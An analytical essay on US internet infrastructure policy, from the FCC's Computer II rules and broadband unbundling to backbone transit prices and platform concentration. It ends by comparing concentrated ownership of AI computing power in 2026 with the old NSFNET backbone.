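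People who call the early internet unregulated usually mean the ISPs. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, credited the FCC, where he worked, with leaving data services alone for three decades, but he also wrote that those services depended on a telephone network the FCC kept open and affordable. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) emphasizes the network more, attributing the internet's early openness to policies that stopped infrastructure owners from shutting out newcomers.

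### Basic and enhanced services

In 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry into computers that customers reached by telephone. Telephone companies used computers to route calls, and other businesses sold data processing to customers who dialled in. The FCC had to decide whether to regulate both. In its final decision, in March 1971, it chose not to regulate data processing because many companies already sold it and others could easily enter the market. The commissioners split 4 to 3, according to the website History of Computer Communications.

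The FCC was more worried about telephone companies that wanted to sell data processing. Such a company could give its competitors worse lines or slower repairs. It could also shift the costs of its data business onto telephone bills, which customers had little choice but to pay. The FCC therefore required telephone companies to sell data processing through a separate subsidiary and to serve that subsidiary and its competitors equally.

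These rules, known as Computer I, soon became hard to apply. Many services both carried messages and processed data, so the FCC had to decide case by case which function predominated. *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), the D.C. Circuit appeals court decision that upheld the next set of rules, describes how the two technologies merged until the old definitions were unworkable.

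Computer II, which the FCC adopted in 1980, used a simpler test. A basic service carries a customer's information without changing it. An enhanced service adds computer processing, for instance to store, alter or search the information. Oxman compares a basic service to an oil pipeline and an ISP to a refinery partway along it. Going online by telephone combined a regulated call with unregulated internet access. Telephone companies had to sell basic service to everyone at published rates, called tariffs, and charge their own enhanced services the same rates.

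The FCC kept the separate-subsidiary rule only for AT&T, which then owned most of the country's local lines. According to the FCC's *Computer III Remand Proceedings* (1990), the subsidiary could not own transmission lines and had to buy transmission at the tariff rate. It needed its own officers, accounts, technicians and advertising, and AT&T's telephone business could not write software for it. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1980), he supported the decision but worried that it might be too restrictive, particularly about who could own lines.

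In 1983, as AT&T was breaking up, the FCC extended the separation requirement to the regional Bell companies, which were taking over its local lines. In 1986 the FCC decided that separation duplicated staff and equipment and kept useful services off the market, so it sought to rely on accounting rules and equal-access plans instead. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990 that separation had raised prices, but overturned the change because the FCC had not shown that accounting rules would stop companies from shifting costs. The FCC gave the Bell companies a waiver while it tried again. Cannon writes in *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* that the companies could still choose between the two systems in 2001.

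The separate subsidiary requirement therefore contributed little to the growth of ISPs in the 1990s, because it didn't apply to the Bell companies during most of the years when ISPs were multiplying. The duty to sell basic service to everyone at the same rate applied throughout. The accounting rules helped the FCC detect some cost shifting. In its 1989 and 1990 rate reviews, the FCC disallowed about $214 million that local telephone companies had put into regulated rates, because the costs belonged to their unregulated business of wiring buildings.

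### How thousands of ISPs reached their customers

An ISP also benefited from several rules that had little to do with data processing.

| Rule | Effect on a dial-up ISP |
|---|---|
| Carterfone decision (1968) and equipment standards (1975) | Customers could plug in any approved modem without asking the telephone company |
| Equal tariffs (from 1971) | The ISP could order lines at the published rate, even if the telephone company was a competitor |
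| Access charge exemption (1983) | The ISP paid a flat monthly business rate, while long-distance companies paid by the minute |
| Universal service subsidies | Over 94 percent of homes had a telephone by 1998 |

The exemption from access charges saved ISPs a great deal of money. If an ISP had to pay the telephone company one cent a minute, a customer who spent an hour a day online would cost it $18 a month in charges, at a time when unlimited internet access sold for about $20.

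By 1999 more than 6,000 ISPs offered dial-up service, and over 95 percent of Americans could choose among at least four local ones. In 2001 Cannon put the number in North America at about 7,100 and said most Americans could choose among seven or more. Some ISPs had only a few hundred customers, while America Online had 18 million. The counts are therefore a poor guide to market shares, but they show that starting an ISP was easy.

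Oxman credits the FCC's rules partly because Europe did worse without them. British customers paid by the minute for local calls, and a British ISP could pay $64,000 a year for a modest leased line, tens of thousands of dollars more than in the United States. He also reports that American ISPs took in over $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe. The revenue comparison is shaky because Greenstein puts American revenue from internet access that year at about $5.6 billion, so Oxman's source probably used a much broader definition of the industry.

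The British example is better evidence for flat-rate calling than for Computer II. State regulators oversaw local telephone rates, and flat monthly rates would have encouraged people to stay online whatever the FCC did about data processing. ISPs also had a head start because most Bell companies did not sell internet access until after 1995. But cheap calls would have been useless without the lines that Computer II guaranteed, although the FCC did not write that rule with the internet in mind.

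The duty covered ISPs' lines to customers but not their connections to backbones. In *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, Kende (2015) recalls how much this contrast struck him when he worked at the FCC.

### Leasing parts of the telephone network

ISPs could use the telephone companies' lines, but few companies could compete with the telephone companies. Congress tried to change this in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act required all telecommunications carriers to connect with one another and put much heavier duties on the incumbents, the companies that already ran local telephone networks.

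Under section 251 of the U.S. Code (2015), an incumbent must let competitors connect at any technically feasible point, with quality at least equal to what it gives itself. It must make room in its buildings for their equipment and sell them its retail services at wholesale prices. It must also lease them "network elements", such as the line to a customer's home, without making them take the rest of the network. This last duty, known as unbundling, let a new company install its own switch and rent only the lines.

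The companies were supposed to negotiate first. If they had not agreed after about four and a half months, either could ask state regulators to arbitrate, and the regulators had to finish within nine months of the original request. The FCC told the regulators to base lease prices on what an efficient new network would cost, which was usually less than the incumbent had spent on its own network. The incumbents took their challenge to this formula to the Supreme Court and lost in 2002.

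The incumbent telephone companies had more success in disputes over what they had to lease to competitors. The Act told the FCC to consider whether lack of access to a network element would "impair" a competitor's ability to offer service. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC had read this test too loosely and ordered it to reconsider its list of elements. The appeals court in Washington rejected later versions in 2002 and 2004, and the FCC then dropped the requirement to lease switches for serving homes and small businesses. A company that built its business on leased elements in 1997 could not know which of them it could still lease in 2005. Speta (2004) concluded in *Deregulating Telecommunications in Internet Time* that the Act had produced more litigation and less local competition than its supporters expected.

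The Act's universal service provisions lasted better. FCC subsidies already kept telephone service affordable for rural and low-income customers, and Congress added schools, libraries and rural health care providers. Senator Inouye's bill would have given such institutions free capacity on private networks, but the Act gave them discounts on commercial service instead. Telecommunications carriers had to contribute to a fund that paid for the discounts, while ISPs did not.

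### Two lines into the same house

By the late 1990s many homes had two lines that could carry broadband. Telephone companies offered digital subscriber line (DSL) service over copper telephone wires, and cable companies offered internet access over the wires they used for television. The FCC ruled in 1998 that DSL transmission was a telecommunications service, so telephone companies had to open it to competitors. In early 1999 the FCC twice declined to impose any such requirement on cable companies.

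Oxman defended the difference in rules, arguing that cable internet was new and that telephone rules might not suit it. The number of cable modems had roughly doubled in the first half of 1999, to nearly a million. The case for patience was reasonable because cable companies were the most likely challengers to the telephone monopoly and still had few customers.

Some cities disagreed and tried to make cable companies carry competing ISPs. Fusco (1999), in *FCC Staff Favor Cable Network Protection*, reported Oxman's suggestion that national rules might be needed to stop the cities. In 2000, Portland, Oregon, lost a court case over its requirement, but the judges also said that cable internet service included a telecommunications service. If that was right, federal law already required cable companies to act as common carriers.

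In 2002 the FCC disagreed with the appeals court that had decided the Portland case. The agency reasoned that customers bought internet access from a cable company as a single product, so the company was selling an "information service" and not selling transmission separately. The court followed its own precedent and overturned the FCC's ruling in 2003, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared* (2005). One of the challengers was Brand X, a small ISP that wanted access to cable lines.

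In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), the Supreme Court restored the FCC's ruling by six votes to three. The 1996 Act's categories came from Computer II. "Telecommunications service" corresponded to basic service, and "information service" to enhanced service. Computer II also required a telephone company that sold enhanced services over its own lines to sell the basic transmission separately. The FCC applied the definitions to cable but not this duty. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, points out that the FCC first drew the distinction because it feared that telephone companies would take over data processing.

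The majority in Brand X found the statute ambiguous and the FCC's reading reasonable, so it left the choice to the agency without deciding whether cable companies ought to share their lines. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the FCC's view to denying that a pizzeria offers delivery because it sells the delivery together with the pizza.

The telephone companies could now say that their largest broadband competitors had no duty to share their lines. One of the telephone companies' own sharing duties was already being phased out. DSL uses higher frequencies than voice calls, and in late 1999 the FCC had required telephone companies to let competitors lease just those frequencies while the telephone company kept the voice service, an arrangement called "line sharing". Without it, a competitor had to lease the whole line, even if the customer wanted to keep the telephone company's voice service.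 A court overturned the requirement in 2002, partly because the FCC had not considered competition from cable, and the FCC began a three-year phase-out in 2003.

In August 2005, less than six weeks after Brand X, the FCC classified the telephone companies' broadband as an information service too. After a one-year transition, the companies could stop selling DSL transmission to independent ISPs. Competitors could still lease whole copper lines, but this didn't help small ISPs that couldn't afford to put equipment in the telephone companies' buildings.

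### Did sharing reduce investment?

The main argument for ending the duties was that companies won't build lines if they must share them cheaply. Suppose a telephone company can spend $100 million on faster lines, with an even chance of earning $160 million or $60 million. The average is $110 million, so the project is worth doing. Now suppose competitors can lease the lines at cost, and do so only if the project succeeds. The company then earns either $100 million or $60 million, an average of $80 million, so it doesn't build.

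A regulator could solve this by setting a higher lease price. In the example, the company breaks even if it can earn $140 million when the project succeeds. The argument is therefore strong against cheap access to new and risky lines, but much weaker against sharing copper wires that telephone customers had paid for decades earlier.

The United States offers a rough test of sharing rules, because telephone companies had to share their DSL lines with competitors and cable companies never had to share theirs. If the rules were holding DSL back, DSL should have gained on cable once the FCC began removing them in 2003. The figures below come from Greenstein.

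| | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSL revenue | $0.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.0 billion | $15.1 billion |
| Cable internet revenue | $0.3 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.4 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Households with broadband | 0.9 million | 9.6 million | 18.5 million | 47.0 million |
| Households with dial-up | 34.5 million | 44.2 million | 41.0 million | 34.7 million |

From 2001 to 2003, cable revenue grew by 184 percent and DSL revenue by 146 percent. From 2003 to 2006, DSL grew faster, by 117 percent against 78 percent for cable. *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan, 2008) makes a similar comparison with subscriber numbers and concludes that deregulation helped DSL. But DSL's share of the two services' combined revenue barely changed, from 52 percent in 2001 to 53 percent in 2006. DSL revenue had also grown twelvefold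 between 1999 and 2001, when the telephone companies' duties were at their heaviest. Those duties may have slowed DSL somewhat, but they didn't prevent it from spreading.

Other countries kept unbundling, and studies of them have produced different findings, partly because they measure different things. Yochai Benkler and colleagues reviewed broadband policy around the world for the FCC in *Next Generation Connectivity* (2010) and found that most of the leading countries had relied on rules requiring companies to share their networks in the move from dial-up to broadband. Those countries also differed from the United States in population density and public spending, so the review can't show how much the rules contributed. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller's *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012) compared more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries over ten years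 and found that access rules reduced investment, both by individual companies and across the industry.

The most detailed evidence comes from Britain, which had required its main telephone company to lease lines to competitors, a policy known as unbundling. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), by Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven, studied local markets across the country. It found that competitors that leased lines increased broadband adoption only in the early years but continued to improve the quality of service. Competition from cable increased both adoption and quality. Unbundling seems to have been most useful where customers had only one line available, though a second line was even better where a company was willing to build one.

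### Why the duty did not follow the customers

The duty to share worked for dial-up because the bottleneck was stable and officials could measure it. An ISP in 1998 needed much the same copper line as a data-processing company in 1971. The FCC could compare the published rate with what the telephone company charged its own subsidiary, and a competitor knew what it was entitled to buy. Once customers moved to broadband, regulators had to decide which parts of a changing network competitors needed and how much a new line should cost. Courts repeatedly made them redo their rules.

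Cable companies escaped the Act's leasing rules, which applied to companies that provided local telephone service on 8 February 1996. The FCC could extend the rules to a newcomer only if the newcomer held a comparable position in the telephone market and had largely replaced the old company there. A cable company could therefore sell broadband to every house in a town without meeting the test. The outcome was also partly the FCC's choice, because it could have imposed common carriage by classifying cable internet as a telecommunications service, as the appeals court wanted.

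A rule that defined the bottleneck as any line a household needed for internet access could have covered cable as well as copper telephone lines. It would also have required the FCC to judge, town by town, whether two competing lines were enough. The copper network is now disappearing. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (April 2026) made it easier for telephone companies to replace their old networks with Internet Protocol networks.

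## Whether the 1990s decisions caused platform and cloud concentration

In 2000 competition authorities feared that one company would control the American backbone. Within two years the industry had too much capacity. Long-distance fibre mileage grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who blamed business plans written in "willful disregard of real demand". Many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, which would have meant sixteenfold growth every year. The American Prospect cited an estimate that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre worldwide and were using only 5 percent of it.

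WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, a month after revealing that it had improperly booked $3.8 billion in expenses. CNN/Money (2002) reported that the company had $107 billion in assets and $41 billion in debt, making the bankruptcy the largest in American history at that point. WorldCom's internet backbone kept running, and analysts told Datamation that this part of the business was still in solid shape. It had held 30 percent of the American backbone market in 2001, more than three times its nearest rival's share.

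The Cato Institute blamed the bust on the FCC, arguing that it had drawn too many companies into the industry by giving newcomers cheap access to the incumbents' networks. That explanation fits the backbone poorly. The FCC's leasing rules covered local networks, and Deseret News reported a glut of long-distance lines but a shortage of fast local connections. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes a less direct role for regulation, in which new rules and new technology together made the market very hard to forecast, and the forecasts turned out badly wrong.

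### New owners and cheaper transit

In 2005 the FCC let two regional Bell companies buy large backbones. SBC acquired AT&T for about $16 billion, and Verizon acquired MCI, the renamed WorldCom, for about $8 billion, according to Next TV's *FCC Approves Verizon-MCI and SBC-AT&T*. In its review of the SBC deal, the FCC (2005) counted six to eight top-tier backbone owners. It found the market less concentrated than when WorldCom merged with MCI, although it lacked complete data and relied on 2003 revenue figures.

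One commissioner said in an FCC statement that the backbone market "has never been regulated" and was competitive enough. The buyers still promised the FCC that for three years they would keep free peering with at least as many backbone companies as before. Ten years after NSFNET closed, officials used merger review to get a weak, temporary version of the interconnection terms that NSF left out of its agreements.

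Two companies on the FCC's list are relevant to the earlier dispute about peering. The largest owners had refused to peer with Level 3, but by 2004 it carried more traffic than AT&T. The FCC thought that SAVVIS, once purely a transit customer, probably belonged in the top tier too, as Kende's argument implied could happen. But both companies had bought networks from the old top group. Level 3 took over Genuity in 2003, as Mullally notes, and SAVVIS bought Cable & Wireless's American network in 2004. Their rise shows that the top group was less closed than it had looked in 2000, but it doesn't prove that a newcomer could join it just by building its own network.

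Transit prices fell throughout.

| Year | Price per megabit per second, per month | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1,200 | United States |
| 2000 | $675 | United States |
| 2003 | $120 | United States |
| 2008 | $12 | United States |
| 2010 | $5 | United States |
| 2026 | $0.08 | Median for very large connections in key US and European cities |

The prices up to 2010 are rough estimates from DrPeering's *A Business Case for Peering in 2010*. According to DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?*, the compiler asked 30 to 50 people at industry conferences, a few times a year, for the going price of transit. His $12 for 2008 is close to the $13 that the research firm TeleGeography found in London, according to Fierce Network. The 2026 price comes from *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026). It applies to far larger connections than anyone bought in 1998, so the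 table somewhat exaggerates the fall. Even so, a video site sending a steady billion bits per second would have paid about $1.2 million a month in 1998 and $5,000 in 2010.

The glut presumably helped at first, since the price fell by 82 percent between 2000 and 2003, but it probably mattered less later. Odlyzko's impression in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023) was that much of the boom-era fibre was never lit because better fibre became available, though companies pulled some of the new fibre through the old empty conduits. Boudreau attributes recent price cuts in the main hubs mostly to new transmission technology.

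Kesan and Shah wanted an interconnection rule, but such a rule can go wrong, as it has in South Korea, where the government mandates the commercial terms on which domestic networks connect. TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia* attributes Seoul's 2026 transit price of $0.82, which had fallen by only 4 percent a year since 2023, to this mandate. Mumbai's price was higher, at $0.97, but was falling by 35 percent a year. This is evidence against officials setting commercial terms, but weaker evidence against the plain duty to connect on equitable terms that Kapor had proposed.

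### Content companies build their own networks

By the late 2000s the largest senders of traffic were starting to bypass the backbones. Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues, in *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic*, measured traffic at 110 network operators between July 2007 and July 2009. At the start, the ten networks with the most traffic were essentially the traditional carriers. By the end, Google had grown from about 1 percent of all traffic between networks to 5.2 percent, which ranked it third, and the cable company Comcast was sixth with 3.1 percent. Much of Google's gain came from moving the traffic of YouTube, which it had bought, onto its own network. Most traffic now went directly from large content companies and hosting services to the networks that served consumers.

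Google, Meta and Netflix have since built networks that keep copies of popular material close to viewers, as *Content and Access Networks Synergies* (2025) describes. Smaller companies can rent the same service from a content delivery network such as Akamai. Over half of all web traffic now travels through such networks, according to *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025). Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix have also been buying or building their own data centres and cable systems, according to The Nation's *Who Owns the Internet?* Telephone companies still own a lot of fibre on land, including 750,000 miles for CenturyLink and 410,000 for AT&T, according to Abraham's *A Series of Tubes*.

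Google was already very large when it moved its traffic off other companies' backbones, so its private network can't have made it large. The network may well protect Google's position now, because Google can deliver video more cheaply than a competitor that pays for transit.

### Did privatization create the dominant firms?

None of the five companies that led the backbone in 2000 became a leader in search, social media or cloud computing. WorldCom went bankrupt, and other companies bought Genuity and AT&T. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and neither took part in NSF's handover. According to *internet, economics of the*, Google and Yahoo were among the firms that "did not need to own a network to compete". The public decision most clearly linked to one of today's largest technology companies is a research grant. Mueller notes that Google began as an NSF-funded project at Stanford.

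Platforms did need commercial access to the Internet. A search engine funded by advertising could not have run its business over NSFNET under the acceptable use policy. But the members of CIX were already carrying commercial traffic in 1991, four years before NSFNET closed. If NSF had kept a public backbone for universities, Google could still have bought transit from UUNET. Better interconnection terms would probably have made transit cheaper in the late 1990s, which would have helped both Google and its competitors.

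Comparison with other countries offers a partial check. Britain made its main telephone company lease lines to competitors and the United States largely stopped doing so, and their broadband markets developed differently as a result. Yet people in both countries use Google, Facebook and Amazon. This can't rule out an effect of access policy on platforms, because the two cases aren't independent. Once Google had grown large in the United States, it could expand into Britain regardless of British leasing rules. The comparison does show that a country can have a competitive broadband market and still depend on a few platforms.

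China is a better test because its leading platforms are Chinese. State-controlled companies own its main backbones, yet it produced Alibaba, which Mueller names alongside Google and Facebook as one of the century's business giants. Public control of the backbone evidently doesn't prevent large platforms from forming, but China differs from the United States in too many other ways for us to conclude much more from the comparison.

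### Did it create a habit of not regulating?

*The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* (Khoo, 2026) lists what American officials did and didn't do as the platforms grew. The 1996 Telecommunications Act protected platforms from liability. In 2007 the government let Google buy DoubleClick, which Khoo calls the largest company in advertising technology. Between 2008 and 2012 Congress passed no bill to restrain the large technology companies. Thierer largely agrees with Khoo that the government held back, but he praises the restraint that Khoo regrets.

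It is much harder to show that the handover of the backbone caused the restraint. NSF's decisions took no power away from the officials who reviewed the DoubleClick purchase. Those officials could still use the merger law that the Department of Justice had used against WorldCom and Sprint seven years earlier. Khoo's chronology shows that regulators held back, but not why. A document in which those officials treated the commercial internet's success as a reason to leave the deal alone would be better evidence. Without one, the influence of the 1990s on later regulators is only a reasonable inference.

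The government did sometimes intervene. Besides blocking WorldCom, it sued Microsoft over its treatment of the browser company Netscape. Mueller says one could argue that Google succeeded because the case had made Microsoft less aggressive, or simply because Google innovated successfully. If the first explanation is right, antitrust enforcement helped create one of today's dominant firms.

The 1996 Act included a specific rule that protected internet companies from liability for what their users posted. Social media companies publish enormous amounts of material they haven't checked, and without this protection they would have had to grow more slowly or check much more of it. The rule probably helped Facebook, but it also helped MySpace and Friendster, so it explains the size of social media better than it explains why Facebook won.

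### Causes that did not depend on the handover

Backbones and social networks both have network effects, but customers of different backbones can reach each other. Economides (2004) argued in *The Economics of the Internet Backbone* that the backbone market was unlikely to become a monopoly, partly because it ran on public protocols and partly because an internet provider or a large website could connect to several backbones at once. A backbone owner would therefore gain little by cutting off a competitor. The fall in prices since then supports this argument, though nobody can know what would have happened if regulators had let WorldCom keep MCI's internet business or buy Sprint.

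Facebook had no such links with other social networks, and Khoo describes it as a "walled garden". If ninety of a person's friends are on Facebook and ten are on MySpace, a person who chooses MySpace cannot reach the ninety from there, and no transit seller can sell them that connection. NSF had required an open protocol for moving packets, but no agency required one for lists of friends. Hardly anyone could have written such a rule in the 1990s, because the services did not exist.

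Search depends less on who else uses it and more on advertising and data. In 2005 Google bought Urchin, whose software counted visitors to websites, and offered the software free as Google Analytics. Buying DoubleClick also gave Google a leading position in placing ads on other companies' sites. A company that sees more visitors can usually target ads better and so earn more to spend on its next product. It is hard to say how much of Google's lead came from this and how much from a better search engine.

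Cloud computing has large economies of scale. Suppose ten retailers each need 100 servers on their busiest day and 20 on every other day. If each owns its equipment, they need 1,000 servers in total. If their busiest days all differ, a cloud company can serve them with 280. The cloud company also spreads the cost of software and engineering over many more customers. Cheap transit was probably a condition for this business, since companies would not have moved their computing to distant data centres if reaching them had been expensive. But cheap transit was available to every cloud company, large or small. Economies of scale explain why small cloud companies struggle, but they do not explain why a market would end up with three large ones instead of ten.

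Acquisitions are the one cause here that officials could readily have stopped. Google bought YouTube and DoubleClick, and Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012. Agencies other than NSF allowed these deals, more than ten years after NSF made its decisions.

### Tarnoff's argument about layers

Tarnoff treats privatization as one long process that moved up the stack, from the "pipes" at the bottom to the sites and apps at the top, so he would reject the way these questions separate the backbone from the platforms. He told Popula (2023) that the pipes were privatized first, in the mid-1990s, and that the application layer followed between the late 1990s and the early 2000s. At each stage, he said, companies "programmed" the profit motive into another layer of the network.

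For the upper layer, he prefers the term "online mall" because he thinks "platform" makes companies sound neutral. He told Hendrix that the owner of an online mall writes the rules, stands between the people who meet there and benefits from network effects. Above all, the owner collects data from everything they do, much as the owner of a real mall collects rent. Cloud computing and software that manages workers extend the same process. His remedy begins at the bottom layer, with the more than 900 American broadband networks that local governments or the networks' own users own. He says these networks tend to offer better service at lower cost than companies like Comcast, and he also values them because their users get a say in how they are run.

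The main weakness of this account is that it uses "privatization" to mean two different things. At the bottom layer, the government gave up a network it had paid for. At the top layer, it had nothing comparable to give up, because Google's search engine and Facebook were private businesses from the start. Tarnoff therefore needs to explain why privatizing the network led to privately owned platforms, and private ownership of the network doesn't explain it. A town that owns its fibre can offer cheaper service, but its residents can still use Facebook. Private ownership of the network also didn't keep noncommercial projects off the internet. Mullally, a critic of privatization, finds it ironic that the public "digital commons" grew in the same years.

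Tarnoff's best answer is the Inouye bill, which would have given public institutions network capacity and paid them to develop material. With steady funding, libraries and broadcasters might have built services that did not need to collect data. That is plausible, but the bill's model was American public broadcasting, which never displaced commercial television and which Tarnoff himself calls much weaker than its counterparts abroad. Publicly funded services might have given people an alternative to Facebook without stopping Facebook from becoming dominant.

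Evidence that network effects and acquisitions made the platforms large also doesn't refute his main complaint, which is about the profit motive rather than concentration.

Kende (2025) sees the same history as a success in *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*. He counts 20 million internet users at the end of 1994 and over 5.5 billion now, and says the decision to leave the internet to commercial forces clearly helped. The handover probably sped up American investment, but most of those 5.5 billion people live in countries that decided for themselves to open their telecommunications markets. NSF therefore can't be credited with the whole increase or blamed for Facebook's dominance.

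### How much each decision explains

| Layer | Decision | What it explains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbones, 1995–2001 | NSF set no interconnection terms | Some of the large owners' staying power, but not their early lead | Refusals to peer are on record; their effect is inferred |
| Backbones after 2001 | The same omission | Little, since new owners reached the top tier and prices collapsed | Prices and FCC findings |
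| Domain names | NSF allowed fees without bidding in 1995, and the government let the contractor keep the registry in 1999 | Most of the .com registry's position | Contracts |
| Home broadband | The FCC declined to open cable lines in 1999 and confirmed this in 2002 | Much of the decline of independent internet providers | Rules are on record; the size of the effect is inferred |
| Social media | Congress protected platforms from liability in 1996 | Some of the industry's growth, little of Facebook's lead | Inference |
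| Search and advertising | NSF and Congress opened the internet to commerce | A necessary condition, but not why Google won | Inference |
| Cloud | NSF left long-distance capacity to private companies | Possibly some of the cheap transit that cloud services needed, little of their concentration | Inference |

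## Who controls AI compute, and how it differs from the old backbone

The leading cloud companies, together with Meta, own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The world's total at least tripled over that period, so these five companies must have bought between 71 and 75 percent of the new computing power.

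Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them, starting from sales. Nvidia designs the chips that supply most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has said that its five largest customers account for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the five using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

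Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them all into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100s because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second. These are peak speeds, and a chip's real usefulness depends on the task. The estimates are good enough to establish that the five companies own well over half of the total, but a change of one or two percentage points in their share means little.

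Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). CoreWeave is a cloud company that specialises in AI.

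| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
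| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips running worldwide at that time at roughly 16 million, so the best-known developers used about 38 percent of the total. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models and the systems that choose ads and posts for social media users.

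Suppliers also invest in their customers and compete with them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic through DeepMind. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, so when chips are short, its managers have to decide how many to give a customer that is also a competitor. In the late 1990s, small networks similarly bought transit from larger backbone owners that competed with them for customers.

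The largest developers have responded by adding suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave. It also agreed to rent part of one xAI data centre and all of another, Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company had built for its own models. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year.

### From public machines to private ones

In the 1980s the American government paid for many of the most powerful computers researchers used. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) describes a network the Department of Energy funded so that fusion physicists could reach the supercomputers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. NSFNET had a similar origin.

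Companies built their own systems instead of taking over those machines. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) trace the current era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers started training models on graphics chips. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained a landmark image-recognition model on two graphics cards, which almost any university could have afforded. Researchers then found that models improved fairly predictably with more computing power, and the amounts they used soon cost more than universities could afford. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

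The hyperscalers could pay for this growth because they already had data centres and large profits from advertising, software and retail. No official ever decided to hand them AI compute, so the history of AI compute has no counterpart to the closing of NSFNET.

### The two infrastructures compared

| Feature | NSFNET backbone, about 1990 | AI compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control at the start | Private lines and equipment, under an agreement with NSF | Private chips and data centres, with no comparable agreement |
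| Yearly spending | About $10 million, of which NSF paid under $3 million | Nearly $1 trillion in capital spending, mostly private |
| Does one user displace another? | Only when lines are congested | Yes, once the chips are busy |
| Network effects | Strong | Weak for the chips themselves |
| Changing supplier | Fairly easy once competitors existed | Possible for the largest developers, but with few suppliers |
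| Obsolescence | Lines became about 800 times faster in roughly six years | The same money buys about 30 percent more computing each year |
| Potential for harm | Misuse by people on the network | Misuse, plus dangerous abilities that a new model may have |

Companies own AI compute, and private companies also owned part of the old backbone. Kahin reported in 1990 that they owned the physical circuits and usually ran the networks too. *Toward a Public Metanetwork* (Kahin and McConnell, 1992) adds that the internet's networks ran on leased lines and needed little capital, and that nearly all of them, except those of federal agencies, were private. NSF paid less than a third of the backbone's yearly cost and about 40 percent of the operating costs of the regional networks it funded. Universities paid for their own campus networks, which by Kahin's very rough estimate cost seven to ten times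 as much each year as the backbone and regional networks combined.

NSF's power came from its agreement with Merit, which let it choose the operator, set the acceptable use policy and decide when to stop paying. NSF got these powers for less than a third of the money because Merit, IBM and MCI wanted the work enough to cover the rest. No agency has an agreement like that with the hyperscalers, so officials can't wait for a contract to run out and then bargain over its renewal, the way the Commerce Department did with Network Solutions.

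### Forty million dollars against a trillion

In *The Economics of the Internet*, MacKie-Mason and Varian put NSF's 1993 payments at $11.5 million for the backbone and about $7 million for regional networks. In 1991 the total was probably $16 million to $17 million. Consumer prices are now about 2.4 times their 1991 level, so federal support then was worth roughly $40 million a year in today's money.

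Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, companies spend $40 million every 21 minutes.

That comparison exaggerates how weak governments have become, because the whole internet was small in 1991. NSF's share of the spending is a better guide. MacKie-Mason and Varian report an estimate, which they admit is a guess, that NSF's subsidy was less than 10 percent of what Americans spent on the internet. EDUCAUSE's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Internet Pricing* also estimates that NSF covered less than 10 percent of institutions' networking costs. Ten percent of today's AI capital spending would be $100 billion a year, nearly as much as Microsoft's capital spending in 2025. Matching the share of the backbone's cost that NSF paid in 1990 would take almost $300 billion.

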